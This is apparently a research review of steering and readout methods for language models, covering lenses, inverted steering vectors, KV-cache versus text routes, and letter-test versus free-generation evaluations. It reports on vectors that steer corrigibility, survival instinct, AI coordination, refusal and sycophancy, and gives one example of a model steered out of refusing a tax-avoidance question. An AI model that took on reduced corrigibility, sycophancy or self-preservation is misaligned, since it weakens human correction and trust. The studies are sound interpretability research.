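Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin" with 92% probability. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the internal state at "Dallas", at layer 21 and with $s = 4$, made it answer "Sacramento" with 89% probability. Across similar two-step questions, swaps at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases. The J-lens also found the state or country at the position where the model gives its answer, but edits there showed that the model didn't use it. Even a correct J-lens reading can therefore identify information that the model doesn't use at that position to answer.

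### Directions for output and for reasoning

Zahedi and colleagues also compared the two lenses as sources of steering directions. In one test, they pushed the last token's state towards a new answer, such as "Tokyo" instead of "Paris". In the other, they left the last token alone and swapped "France" for "Japan" in the state at the country's token, so that the model would have to work out "Tokyo". As an upper reference point, they copied the whole state from a prompt that named Japan.

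| Task | Layer from which a logit-lens push works | Layer from which a J-lens push works | Success of a J-lens swap | Success of copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 7 | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 88% |

A push counts as working if it makes the new answer the top prediction for at least 90% of items. In the early layers, the logit-lens direction for a word passes through the residual stream almost unchanged and sets the output. The J-lens direction represents something that later layers usually turn into the word, so it has little effect at the last token until near the final layers. The two directions for the same word were almost perpendicular at layer 8 (cosine 0.06) and became similar only near the final layers.

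The swaps reverse the pattern. At the layers where J-lens swaps worked best, logit-lens swaps succeeded in only 2% of cases for capitals and 16% for companies, and random edits of the same size succeeded in at most 1%. The successful swaps moved the state by just 1% to 5% of its length, while the pushes were as long as the state itself. For these factual questions, a small internal change can therefore produce a different answer, but the logit lens is a poor guide to which change will do so. A next-token readout at the answer would still register the full effect, because Zahedi and colleagues measured it there.

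J-lens swaps failed for antonyms and translations even though copying the whole state worked. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in $J_\ell$. A country's name has a fairly consistent effect across contexts, but a word such as "flat" has many senses, which the average mixes together. Words with more dictionary senses did rank lower in the J-lens at their own token. For "comfortable", the lens listed formatting code until layer 12, and the word first entered the top five at layer 23. By then, the relevant information had already passed to later tokens, so changing that position had no effect.

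They also looked for answers before a model had written any reasoning. With step-by-step prompts, the correct answer was already the top word somewhere in the residual stream for 89% to 92% of questions that needed only retrieval, and for 39% to 63% of questions that needed several steps. Distractors reached the top for at most 5% of questions. The exception was ordering puzzles, where the answer appeared only during the last steps of the written reasoning. A next-token readout taken before the reasoning would show how the reasoning begins, not the answer. But the J-lens found answers just one or two layers earlier than the logit lens did, so looking at intermediate layers mattered more than the choice of lens.

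### Concepts longer than one token

Both lenses score one vocabulary token at a time, but many concepts span several. After a clue describing gravity strong enough to trap light, the J-lens may rank "black" highly, but "black" could begin "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because the sum would be the same for "hole black".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes extensions for longer phrases, including the Template Lens, which needs a list of concepts prepared in advance, and the Oracle Lens, which requires training additional models to decode phrases. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose a lighter method called the Concept Lens. It takes promising first tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete them into phrases, using the original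 prompt as context. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed text that instructs the model to keep the concept in mind, followed by an unrelated fact about France. Subtracting the usual average from the model's states during that fact gives a vector for the whole phrase. The method ranks phrases by how well their vectors match the state being examined.

Gong and colleagues tested the Concept Lens on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts in five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Completing each prompt required an intermediate concept that the prompt described only indirectly. The Concept Lens ranked this concept in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from a related method called the R-lens. The Template Lens did so for 21.7%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to 80–99%, so the main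 difficulty was generating that phrase as a candidate.

The model sees the original prompt while proposing phrases, so it could infer concepts from the prompt that aren't in its state. The separate scoring step reduces this risk, as do swaps, in which replacing one phrase's vector with another's shifted the model's answers in the expected direction. In one example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but the Concept Lens produced the phrase "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory one.

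### When detecting a concept doesn't allow control

Better readouts help researchers find a concept but don't ensure that they can change it. Braun linked reliable steering to good separation between states with and without a behaviour. But steering along some directions with good separation reliably does the opposite of what researchers intend. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) call these directions inverted steering vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*.

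They studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of five concepts, including corrigibility and myopia (a preference for short-term rewards), they computed a vector for a head by subtracting its average output on texts without the concept from its average output on texts with it. Texts with the concept score higher on an inverted vector than texts without it, yet adding the vector makes the concept less common in the model's answers and subtracting it makes the concept more common. This reversal held on average across questions, whereas earlier reports described steering that backfired on a minority of inputs.

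The researchers found a sign of inversion inside the network. They steered one head and measured the response of later heads that also separated the concept well:

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_\alpha]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(S)}}$$

$S$ is the later head's projection on its own concept direction without steering, and $X_\alpha$ is how much that projection changes when steering is applied with strength $\alpha$. Adding a regular vector raised the projections in later heads, while adding an inverted one lowered them, as if the concept were absent. This difference let the researchers choose the sign of each vector without generating any text. Reversing the inverted vectors improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The researchers present the pattern as a symptom of inversion, not its cause, so it remains unclear why a head that detects a concept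 would suppress it.

Training can also change how a model's representations relate to its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained assistant versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Linear probes on the models' states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them in the wrong order.

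Laubrock measured the answers with $d'$, the distance between the two kinds of text in standard deviations. A general bias towards answering "human" doesn't affect $d'$. A negative value means the evidence favours the wrong answer. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. In two models with checkpoints from several stages of training, Laubrock swapped internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers onwards, states at the positions after the text, but not at the text itself, carried the change in the answers.

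The direction of the change depended on the task. Probes recovered the truth of statements containing negations almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers until post-training corrected them. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at identifying who wrote newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages became inverted.

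In the authorship experiment, a simple classifier that counted short word sequences also separated the texts well, so the probes may have picked up stylistic features that the models represent for other purposes. The result therefore does not establish that the models had judged who wrote each text. This objection is weaker for the negation results, because post-trained models later used the information. Both results suggest that a concept direction found in one version of a model may affect answers differently in another, even if the two versions represent the text in much the same way.

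### Reading the difference between two states

Subtracting one state from another can help when common words obscure the relevant information. In Tuomi's main example, the logit lens gave mostly function words such as "not" and "more" at intermediate layers for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting the second state from the first cancelled what they shared, leaving "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 onwards. The reverse subtraction gave words about pets, such as "grooming" and "Paw".

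This contrastive projection needs no training, but it depends on a careful choice of prompts. Tuomi gives three rules:

- Put some shared text before the difference, because the first token's state is about twenty times as long as the others and can swamp the result.
- Read both prompts at the same word. Comparing prompts that ended in "dull" and "boring" produced mostly word endings such as "ly" and "ers" until the last few layers.
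- To find information held for later use, choose prompts with the same predicted next token. The shared prediction then cancels, as it did at "Japan".

To check whether the words themselves were meaningful, Tuomi compared five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The same distinction appeared in all five, but the top-ten token lists overlapped by only 0.08 on average. The words can show that a network separates two prompts, but they aren't a stable description of how it represents the difference. Tuomi also selected the published examples from several hundred readings, so they don't show how often the method gives a clear result.

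Nor does an unreadable difference mean that nothing relevant has changed. A component that points at a particular token appears near the top of the list only if it makes up more than a certain share of the difference:

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

$V$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the state. With 50,000 tokens and 2,560 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.9% of the squared length. Averaging several well-matched differences lowers the threshold by cancelling unrelated variation, but this helps only if the information lies along a token's direction. Nadaf's function vectors are already averages of many states with and without examples, yet they projected to unrelated tokens even when they steered the model successfully.

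## Whether the effect travels through the written text or through stored internal states

Suppose we steer a model for its first 20 tokens and then stop. If the concept still affects the text 200 tokens later, something must have carried the effect forward. It could be the words: once the steered model has written "bride", any model continuing the text is likely to stay with weddings. It could also be the key-value cache, where traces of the steered states remain but nobody could detect them by reading the text. (If steering stays on, it also pushes the model directly at every new token, which makes both routes harder to see.)

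If the text carries the whole effect, researchers can explain a steered completion by finding where its wording changed. If the cache carries part of the effect, that analysis will miss that part, and the same conversation could continue differently depending on whether the program kept the cache or recomputed it from the text.

### The replay test and its mirror image

The replay test measures how much of a steering effect passes through the written text alone. Researchers steer a model toward a concept while it writes an opening, then give that opening to an unsteered copy, which computes its own cache and writes the rest. They score only the rest, because the opening already contains the effects of steering. If the text carries the whole effect, the concept should appear as often in the copy's continuation as it does when the original model continues with steering switched off and its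 cache intact.

The reverse experiment keeps the text fixed. The model processes the same opening once with steering and once without, then generates continuations without steering in both cases. Any systematic difference between the two sets of continuations must come from the cache.

Together the tests give four conditions. The table shows made-up shares of continuations that contain a concept.

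| Opening | Cache computed without steering | Cache computed with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written without steering | 10% | 13% |
| Written with steering | 45% | 60% |

The total effect is 50 points, which we can split as follows:

$$60 - 10 = \underbrace{(45 - 10)}_{\text{words}} + \underbrace{(60 - 45)}_{\text{cache}}$$

The words account for 35 points and the cache for 15. But when the opening is written without steering, a steered cache adds only 3 points. In this example, the cache matters mostly when the words already fit the concept, so researchers would need to report both comparisons.

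An early word can also affect much later text, as when the first token changed the length of a model's working. This is still an effect of the text, because an unsteered copy of the model would reproduce it given the same text.

In some cases, the architecture alone determines the answer. A state at one layer can influence later positions only through the keys and values of higher layers. Steering after the last layer therefore doesn't change the cache, and can affect later tokens only through the generated text. One example is the last-layer vector that improved a model's maths mainly by making it begin with "To". By contrast, the wedding vector altered states only in the prompt, so its effect must have reached the first generated token through the cache. After that, a wedding word in the text could have kept the topic going.

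Both routes therefore exist, and the dispute is about how much each contributes over a long completion.

### "Okay" as a cue

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, ran a close variant of the replay test, in which the altered model had different weights instead of an added vector. They compared Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, with a version that reinforcement learning had made better at maths. When the base model continued from openings that the trained model had written, it matched the trained model's accuracy. The base model computed its own internal states for those openings, so the text alone was enough to raise its accuracy to that level.

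When the researchers made the base model start its answers with two tokens, a full stop with a paragraph break and then "Okay", its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the trained model. In Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, matching its trained counterpart. Given the same text, the base and trained models differed most in their predictions at the first two positions and made similar predictions afterwards. However, none of the openings the researchers tried helped Llama-3.1-8B.

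The cue works through an association in the training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the training stage. Starting with "Chicken" gave 37% accuracy after training on the edited data and 2% after training on the unedited data.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the cue's effect on the model's internal states. They compared states at layer 24 with about 48,000 states from training documents and recorded what share of the ten most similar came from reasoning examples. In maths answers where the model started a paragraph with "Okay" unprompted, the share was 100% at that word and still 77% after 255 tokens. It was about 60% after randomly chosen paragraph starts. In web documents, the share was 79% at "Okay" but fell to 5% within eight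 tokens, close to the level elsewhere in those documents.

The keys and values for "Okay" stayed in the cache in both settings, so their presence alone can't sustain the shift. The more likely explanation is that the maths answers went on to contain reasoning, and each new stretch kept the states close to those for other reasoning text. But the two settings also differed before "Okay", and the web documents were fixed texts, so the model couldn't write its own continuation.

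Inserting the cue partway through an answer gave a similar result. Adding "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but accuracy was only 23% to 30% when it was added at the third to sixth paragraphs. Every insertion initially moved the internal states towards those seen in reasoning examples, but the shift lasted through the next 128 tokens only for insertions at the first two paragraphs. A large internal change at one token can therefore disappear quickly if the surrounding text doesn't support it.

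### One state from a chain of thought

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B grade-school maths questions with two prompts. One asked for step-by-step working, known as a chain of thought, and the other for only a number. Using a technique called patching, they then copied the internal state at one token of the working into the last token of the number-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model write the rest.

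With the number-only prompt and no patch, Llama answered 8.7% of questions correctly and Qwen 19.8%. When they wrote out their working, they answered 84.6% and 89.2% correctly. For more than 99% of questions, at least one patch led to the correct answer, including nearly all the questions that Llama had got wrong when it wrote out its working.

That figure overstates how reliable a single patch is. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the working at about half the layers, and counted a question as a success if any attempt worked. Average success rates at individual layers ranged from 18% to 35%. They also replaced the copied state in successful patches with a random vector of the same length. About 21% still produced the correct answer, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model's tendency to answer with just a number.

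When a patch led Llama to write out full working, its answer was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only an answer. States from early in the working were most useful when the model had room to write. With longer output limits, the best single combination of early position and layer worked for 71% to 80% of questions, compared with at most 24% for combinations from later in the working. This suggests that many patches succeed by getting the model to write out a solution, which then helps it reach the answer.

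Patches at intermediate layers could act through either route, because they alter both the next word and the cache. Patches after the last layer can act only through the next word. In Qwen, these had the highest success rate of any layer, 35.3%, compared with 19.8% accuracy without a patch. The study wasn't designed to separate the routes, but this result shows that changing one word can change the whole solution even when the patch doesn't alter the cache.

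### Swapping caches between personas

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the other route in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*. They used two system prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, one describing a terse emergency nurse and the other describing Priya, an anxious recent graduate of a coding bootcamp. The user asked why a sourdough starter had died.

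The researchers saved the cache from a run with Priya's prompt. They then ran the model with the nurse's prompt and, after every token, overwrote the cache with Priya's, either at all layers or within a range of layers. To measure the internal effect, they calculated the layer 28 state's distance from a typical nurse state minus its distance from a typical Priya state, so a positive result means the state is closer to Priya's. To measure expression, they counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp".

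Replacing the cache in this first experiment changes the text the model is continuing as well as the persona, because the model can access earlier words only through the cache. The saved cache contained the answer from Priya's run rather than the words the altered model had just written. This mismatch may explain some of the repetition in its output, such as "three months, three months, three months", although Sun and colleagues do not determine the cause.

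They therefore ran a control, nearly the reverse of the replay test, in which both caches processed the same tokens and differed only in the system prompt.

| Layers replaced | Tokens behind the two caches | Shift towards Priya at layer 28 | Priya phrases per 100 words | Distinct words divided by all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Different | −1.38 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
| 1–8 | Identical | −1.09 | 0.0 | 0.82 |
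| 9–20 | Different | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 9–20 | Identical | 3.60 | 10.7 | 0.60 |
| 21–31 | Different | 4.09 | 10.3 | 0.39 |
| 21–31 | Identical | 2.42 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| All | Different | 3.96 | 21.8 | 0.65 |
| All | Identical | 2.83 | 3.3 | 0.57 |

When the tokens were identical, replacing layers 9 to 20 still moved the state almost as far towards Priya as before. The researchers conclude that imported words can't be the only cause of the shift.

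Replacements that moved the state further did not always make the text express the persona more. In the first experiment, replacing the middle layers, the late layers or the whole cache moved the state by similar amounts, but only replacing the middle layers produced many Priya phrases without much repetition. In the control, replacing the whole cache moved the state further than replacing the late layers but produced about a third as many Priya phrases. Partial replacement also had a disproportionately small effect. An even mixture of the two caches at layers 9 to 20 produced 3.2 phrases per 100 words, about a fifth as many as full replacement.

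The control doesn't remove all of the text's influence. The shared tokens came from a run that the intervention had already affected, so Priya-like words among them could have shifted the state. Measuring an unaltered nurse run on exactly the same tokens would show how much the text shifted it. The overwriting also continued throughout generation, so the experiment doesn't test whether a brief early change persists.

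The behavioural evidence is even weaker. Each condition had ten samples of at most 50 tokens. All the samples used the same question and the same pair of personas, which were chosen because they were unusually far apart. Most of the Priya phrases are hesitations and apologies, which a model might also produce when its text breaks down. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have controlled the persona itself.

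They turned to the cache because the effect of steering at layers 24 and 28 didn't seem to last. By the next token, the state at the steered layer had moved back by almost exactly the amount they had added, which they interpret as the model restoring its usual state. But steering a layer changes the cache only above that layer, so a measurement at the steered layer can detect an effect at the next token only if the steering changes the text. Otherwise, the state there would return to normal even if the higher layers still held a strong trace of the steering.

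### Representations that drift over a conversation

Tracking a state's projection on a fixed concept direction can mislead researchers who want to follow an effect through a long text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show why in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a classifier on the states of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Some of the training questions followed an instruction to answer everything with its opposite, so that the classifier's direction would track truth and not just the answer the model was expected to give.

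They then gave the model scripted conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it claimed spiritual powers and described itself as a god. By the end, the direction had reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that false answers looked more factual than true ones. It stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 78% to zero on questions about the spiritual conversation but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

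Gemma had written neither script. When the researchers had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, with nearly the same user messages, its representations changed in a similar way. The text was therefore enough to produce the drift, regardless of who wrote it. But the researchers didn't alter the model's internal states, so the text fully determined the cache, and the study couldn't detect any separate contribution from the cache.

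The drift seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. The emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found no persistent emotional state. Science-fiction stories, including one about a language model becoming conscious, caused much less change than conversations. A final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims partly undid the drift.

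The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed the model towards answering "yes" when no conversation came before the question. After the spiritual conversation, the same push made "no" more likely on questions about that topic. After the conversation about consciousness, it still made "yes" more likely. These tests used states from just before the answer, so the steering direction wasn't the same as the one for factuality. Even so, they show that steering with the same vector could promote a concept early in a text and suppress it later.

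### What would separate the two routes

So far, the evidence is stronger that the effect travels through the written text. Words alone reproduced the gain from reinforcement learning in Olmo, and a single word carried the effect of last-layer patches in Qwen. The persona experiment makes it plausible that the cache also contributes, but doesn't show how much or for how long.

A decisive experiment would test all four conditions in the replay table with one model, one prompt and a steering vector that the researchers switch off after the opening. They should keep or recompute the whole cache, because the states at different generated tokens hold complementary information. To allow for drift, they should measure how often the concept appears in the continuation rather than rely on a projection.

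Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to steer after the last layer, which should give identical results for kept and recomputed caches, so any difference would reveal a fault in the procedure. The second is to steer with a random vector of the same length, which would show how much of the cache effect comes from general disruption.

The experiment would also need far more than ten completions per condition. In the made-up example, the cache raised the share of continuations with the concept by 15 points, from 45% to 60%. With ten completions per condition, the standard error of that difference would be 22 points. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 87 completions per condition.

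The relative importance of the two routes may also change as the text gets longer. A trace in the cache could affect the first few words after steering stops, and those words could carry the effect from then on. To test this, researchers could let the model generate 50 tokens with its steered cache, then feed all the text so far to an unsteered copy. If both continued the text in the same way, the words would be carrying the effect by that point.

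## Whether single-token tests predict what the model writes

Experiments on whole completions, such as the replay test, need a lot of generated text. Many steering studies instead use the letter test, which compares the logits of the answers A and B with and without steering. A sycophancy vector passes the test if it raises the logit of the answer that agrees with the user. This doesn't show whether the vector would also make the model's own writing more sycophantic.

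### The case for the answer letter

The letter test is precise, takes little compute, needs no judge model, and can register a shift too small to change the answer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used it in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* to test steering on 40 datasets at seven strengths. They accept that written answers ultimately matter most, but say these are hard to score objectively.

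Tan and colleagues defend the letter test, which compares the logits of A and B, partly because these two letters consistently had the highest logits. The comparison therefore doesn't leave out a more likely token. They also cite a finding by Rimsky and colleagues that when an answer begins with a letter, the rest usually fits the option with that label. They take this as evidence that the model "decides" at the letter how to behave.

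If so, the letter is a forking token, and measuring there makes sense. But the evidence comes from answers that begin with a letter, whereas a model answering an open question is given no list of options and has no label to write. Tan and colleagues didn't test written answers, and they acknowledge the multiple-choice format as a limitation.

The opening words of a free-form answer may not determine the rest of it either. In an example from Raj (2026), *How Far Can You Steer?*, Llama 3.1 8B was steered away from refusing and asked how to avoid paying taxes. It began by saying it couldn't provide that information, then listed general tips for reducing a tax bill. A readout at the opening would have classified this answer as a refusal. Raj chose the example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

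*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives the letter test more direct support. It compares four ways of building steering vectors for seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. The difference of means had the best letter scores for all seven. The model also answered open questions, and GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer matched the behaviour. On these ratings, the difference of means came first for four behaviours and second for the other three, behind a vector made from a classifier's weights.

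The ranking of methods partly carried over to written answers, but the size of the effects did not. The table compares steering towards each behaviour with steering away from it, using difference-of-means vectors.

| Behaviour | Difference in the target letter's probability (percentage points) | Difference in written score (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64 | 0.40 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 61 | 2.28 |
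| Coordinating with other AIs | 55 | 0.22 |
| Self-awareness | 50 | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 40 | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 | 0.44 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 33 | 2.66 |

One-boxing had the smallest effect on letters and the largest on text, while refusal had the largest on letters and almost the smallest on text. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.46. Seven behaviours are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one.

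Im and Li also used different vectors in the two tests. For the open questions, they built new ones from the model's states at the end of complete written answers. They tuned the steering strength for the letter test but fixed it for the open questions. Their results are therefore evidence about which methods work, but only weak evidence about whether a given vector's score on the letter test predicts its effect on the text the model writes.

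### The same vectors in both tests

Gao and colleagues ran both tests on the same vectors. They reproduced Rimsky and colleagues' vectors for hallucination (making up facts), refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 chat models. The models answered open questions in up to 100 tokens with greedy decoding. Three judge models scored each of the 918 answers from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the researchers used the median.

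Averaged over the two models, steering raised the written score by 1.60 for hallucination (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44) and by 1.11 for sycophancy (0.57 to 1.75). For refusal, the change was −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18), which is indistinguishable from zero. The letter test gave different results for sycophancy and refusal. On that test, steering changed the log-likelihood margin by −0.48 for sycophancy and raised it by about 3.3 for both refusal and hallucination.

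The results for each model, with 95% intervals, are more uneven than these averages.

| Behaviour | Model size | Change in letter margin | Change in written score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7 billion | 2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13 billion | 3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7 billion | 2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
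| Refusal | 13 billion | 3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7 billion | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13 billion | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

The effect on the written text is clear only in the larger model for hallucination and only in the smaller one for sycophancy. (The paper doesn't explain why the two hallucination figures average 1.5, slightly below the 1.60 in its main results.) The mismatch is most consistent for refusal, where the letter margin rose sharply in both models but the text hardly changed.

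Errors by the judges are unlikely to explain all of this. Two people scored 180 of the answers without knowing the model or the steering strength. One of the paper's authors, also without that information, settled the 17 cases where their scores differed by at least three points. The correlation between the judges' scores and the final human scores was 0.93. The rank correlation was lower for refusal (0.65) than for hallucination (0.97).

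The letter test used strengths of up to 1, and the written test used strengths of up to 2. The refusal vector failed to change the text even at twice the strength that had changed the letters, so the push was not too weak to affect refusals either. The difference in strength makes the sycophancy result harder to interpret, because the stronger push might also have changed the letters.

A simpler explanation for refusal is that the models would have refused the same requests without steering. GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, recorded a change of exactly zero with a zero-width interval, as we would expect if each request got the same score with and without steering. In that case, the vector could have added several points to the log-odds of refusing without changing any answers, as the tipping view predicts for choices that aren't close.

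### The same strength in both tests

Raj used the same strength as well as the same vectors, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He chose each vector's layer from letter scores, then chose the strength that gave the largest letter effect without lowering scores on three standard benchmarks by more than a fixed margin. He made no further changes.

On the letter test, the learned vectors reliably raised the target answer's probability. Across 109 combinations of vector and strength, the average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the gain was specific to the learned directions.

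For the written test, each model answered 24 open prompts per behaviour with greedy decoding. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4, without information about which model or type of steering had produced them. Raj didn't check these scores against human scores.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
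| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy scores followed the intended order. Steering away from refusal made the models refuse less, but steering towards it didn't make them refuse more. The models had room to refuse more here, because the unsteered average was well below 4. Hallucination rose when Raj steered in either direction.

Unfamiliar questions don't seem to explain why the hallucination vectors failed. Raj also tried them on 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that wasn't used to build or tune the vectors. In seven of eight cases, the letter probabilities moved in the intended direction, with intervals that excluded zero. The vectors' effects no longer followed the intended order when the models had to write their own answers.

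Gao and colleagues did find a clear rise in hallucination, but only in their model with 13 billion parameters. Their smaller model, which is one of Raj's four, matched Raj's averages, with a clear increase in sycophancy and no clear change in hallucination. With only one larger model, we can't tell whether size explains the difference.

### Mismatches in both directions

For refusal, the answer letters changed but the generated text did not. The opposite happened for sycophancy in the smaller Llama 2 model.

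Raj's data contain a similar case. He built separate sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and questions about politics. Steering towards sycophancy on questions of the same kind changed the probability of the sycophantic answer by between −1.2 and 3 percentage points, but vectors built from both kinds of question raised the score for written answers from 2.29 to 2.77. The comparison is imperfect because the vectors weren't identical and a probability that is already high has little room to rise.

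The sycophancy results fit the explanations already discussed for silent readouts. But of these, only the tipping view can explain why a large change at the answer letter would not change the written answer, and only in cases where the model would have refused or complied anyway.

Another possibility is that some vectors mainly affect how the model chooses between displayed options. The model could use the altered part of its state when it compares A with B but make little use of it when it writes freely. If so, even a perfect measurement at the answer letter would not show how the vector affects free writing.

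### Vectors that follow the letter

When Gao and colleagues reassigned the letters in their experiments on social norms, steering often followed the old letter instead of its meaning. To locate the part of the steering vector responsible, they calculated which directions in the internal state most influenced the differences between the letters' logits for each of four models. The part of the vector along those directions made up 15% of its squared length but produced 96% of its effect on the old letters, while the rest produced 1%.

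The position from which the vectors are taken also matters. The original vectors came from just before the answer, after the model had read the options. Vectors taken from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had 98% less effect on the old letters. However, their effect on the intended meaning also fell by more than half, so the earlier position didn't yield a better concept vector.

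Averaging the vectors built under each of the six possible assignments of letters to meanings worked better. The effect on the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the effect on the words themselves ("taboo", "normal" and "expected") rose from 2.85 to 3.91. A researcher who looked only at the original letters would have wrongly concluded that averaging made the vector worse.

These results are limited by the unsteered models' accuracy, which was only 47% to 51% on the scenarios, compared with 33% for guessing. The pattern did hold for questions they got right under every assignment. Also, one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the meaning more than the letter in a fuller test that varied the order of the options and used other labels, such as X, Y and Z, as well.

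A preference for one letter also doesn't explain the refusal mismatch. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the refusal and hallucination questions, steering towards the intended answer kept 94% to 110% of its effect. A vector that only favoured one letter would have pushed towards the wrong answer after the swap. The refusal vector therefore affected the choice between the two meanings, at least when the question showed both.

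### Averages and broken text

The gap could still come from averaging over different prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the effect of a single steering vector varied widely from question to question, and in several datasets it shifted the model away from the target answer on almost half the questions. Some of this variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when building the vectors. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove this variation, because the letter changed how strongly the model responded to steering.

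Im and Li found a similar split. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the difference-of-means vector lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. This method still had the best overall averages of the four because it helped so much on the other questions.

With this much variation, a few dozen open prompts could easily give a different average from a separate set of multiple-choice questions, even if the format made no difference to any single prompt. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask the same questions in both formats and compare the results question by question, which the published averages don't allow.

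Some answers in Raj's experiment never ended, even after he raised the limit from 2,056 to 4,096 tokens. All of them came from Llama 3.1 8B, on seven of its 24 prompts when the model was steered away from refusal and on five of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts from all three conditions for that model, leaving 276 of the 288 sets of answers. The letter test could not detect this problem because it never ran the model past the first token of an answer.

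Removing sets can't have obscured a large increase in refusal. Even if steering towards refusal had moved all seven missing sets from 0 to 4, the average over all 96 refusal sets would have risen by only about 0.2. The hallucination result is less certain because, at the extremes, the five missing sets could cancel the rise from steering towards hallucination or nearly double it.

General damage to the model could also explain why hallucination rose in both directions, since a model that makes more mistakes would look more prone to hallucination either way. At the strengths Raj used for the written test, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by an average of 10 percentage points, although the drop was clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Scoring written answers under random vectors would test this explanation, but Raj used his random vectors only in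 the letter test.

Broken text is a poor explanation for the sycophancy results, which moved in the intended order, and for the refusal vector that left the text of two Llama 2 models unchanged. Format, averaging and broken text may each explain part of the gap between single-token tests and generated text, but none explains all of it.

### What no experiment has measured together

To find where a mismatch arises, researchers would need to measure three changes for the same vector, strength and prompts: in the internal state at later layers, in a token-level readout, and in a set of sampled completions. None of the four studies of letter tests reports all three. Raj's comes closest. It reports the size of each push relative to the typical internal state, but not the resulting change at later layers, and its single greedy answer per prompt can't show how often a behaviour occurs. *Towards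 Understanding Steering Strength* reports both token probabilities and judged completions over a range of strengths, but uses them to test the predicted shape of each curve, not whether one measurement predicts the other.

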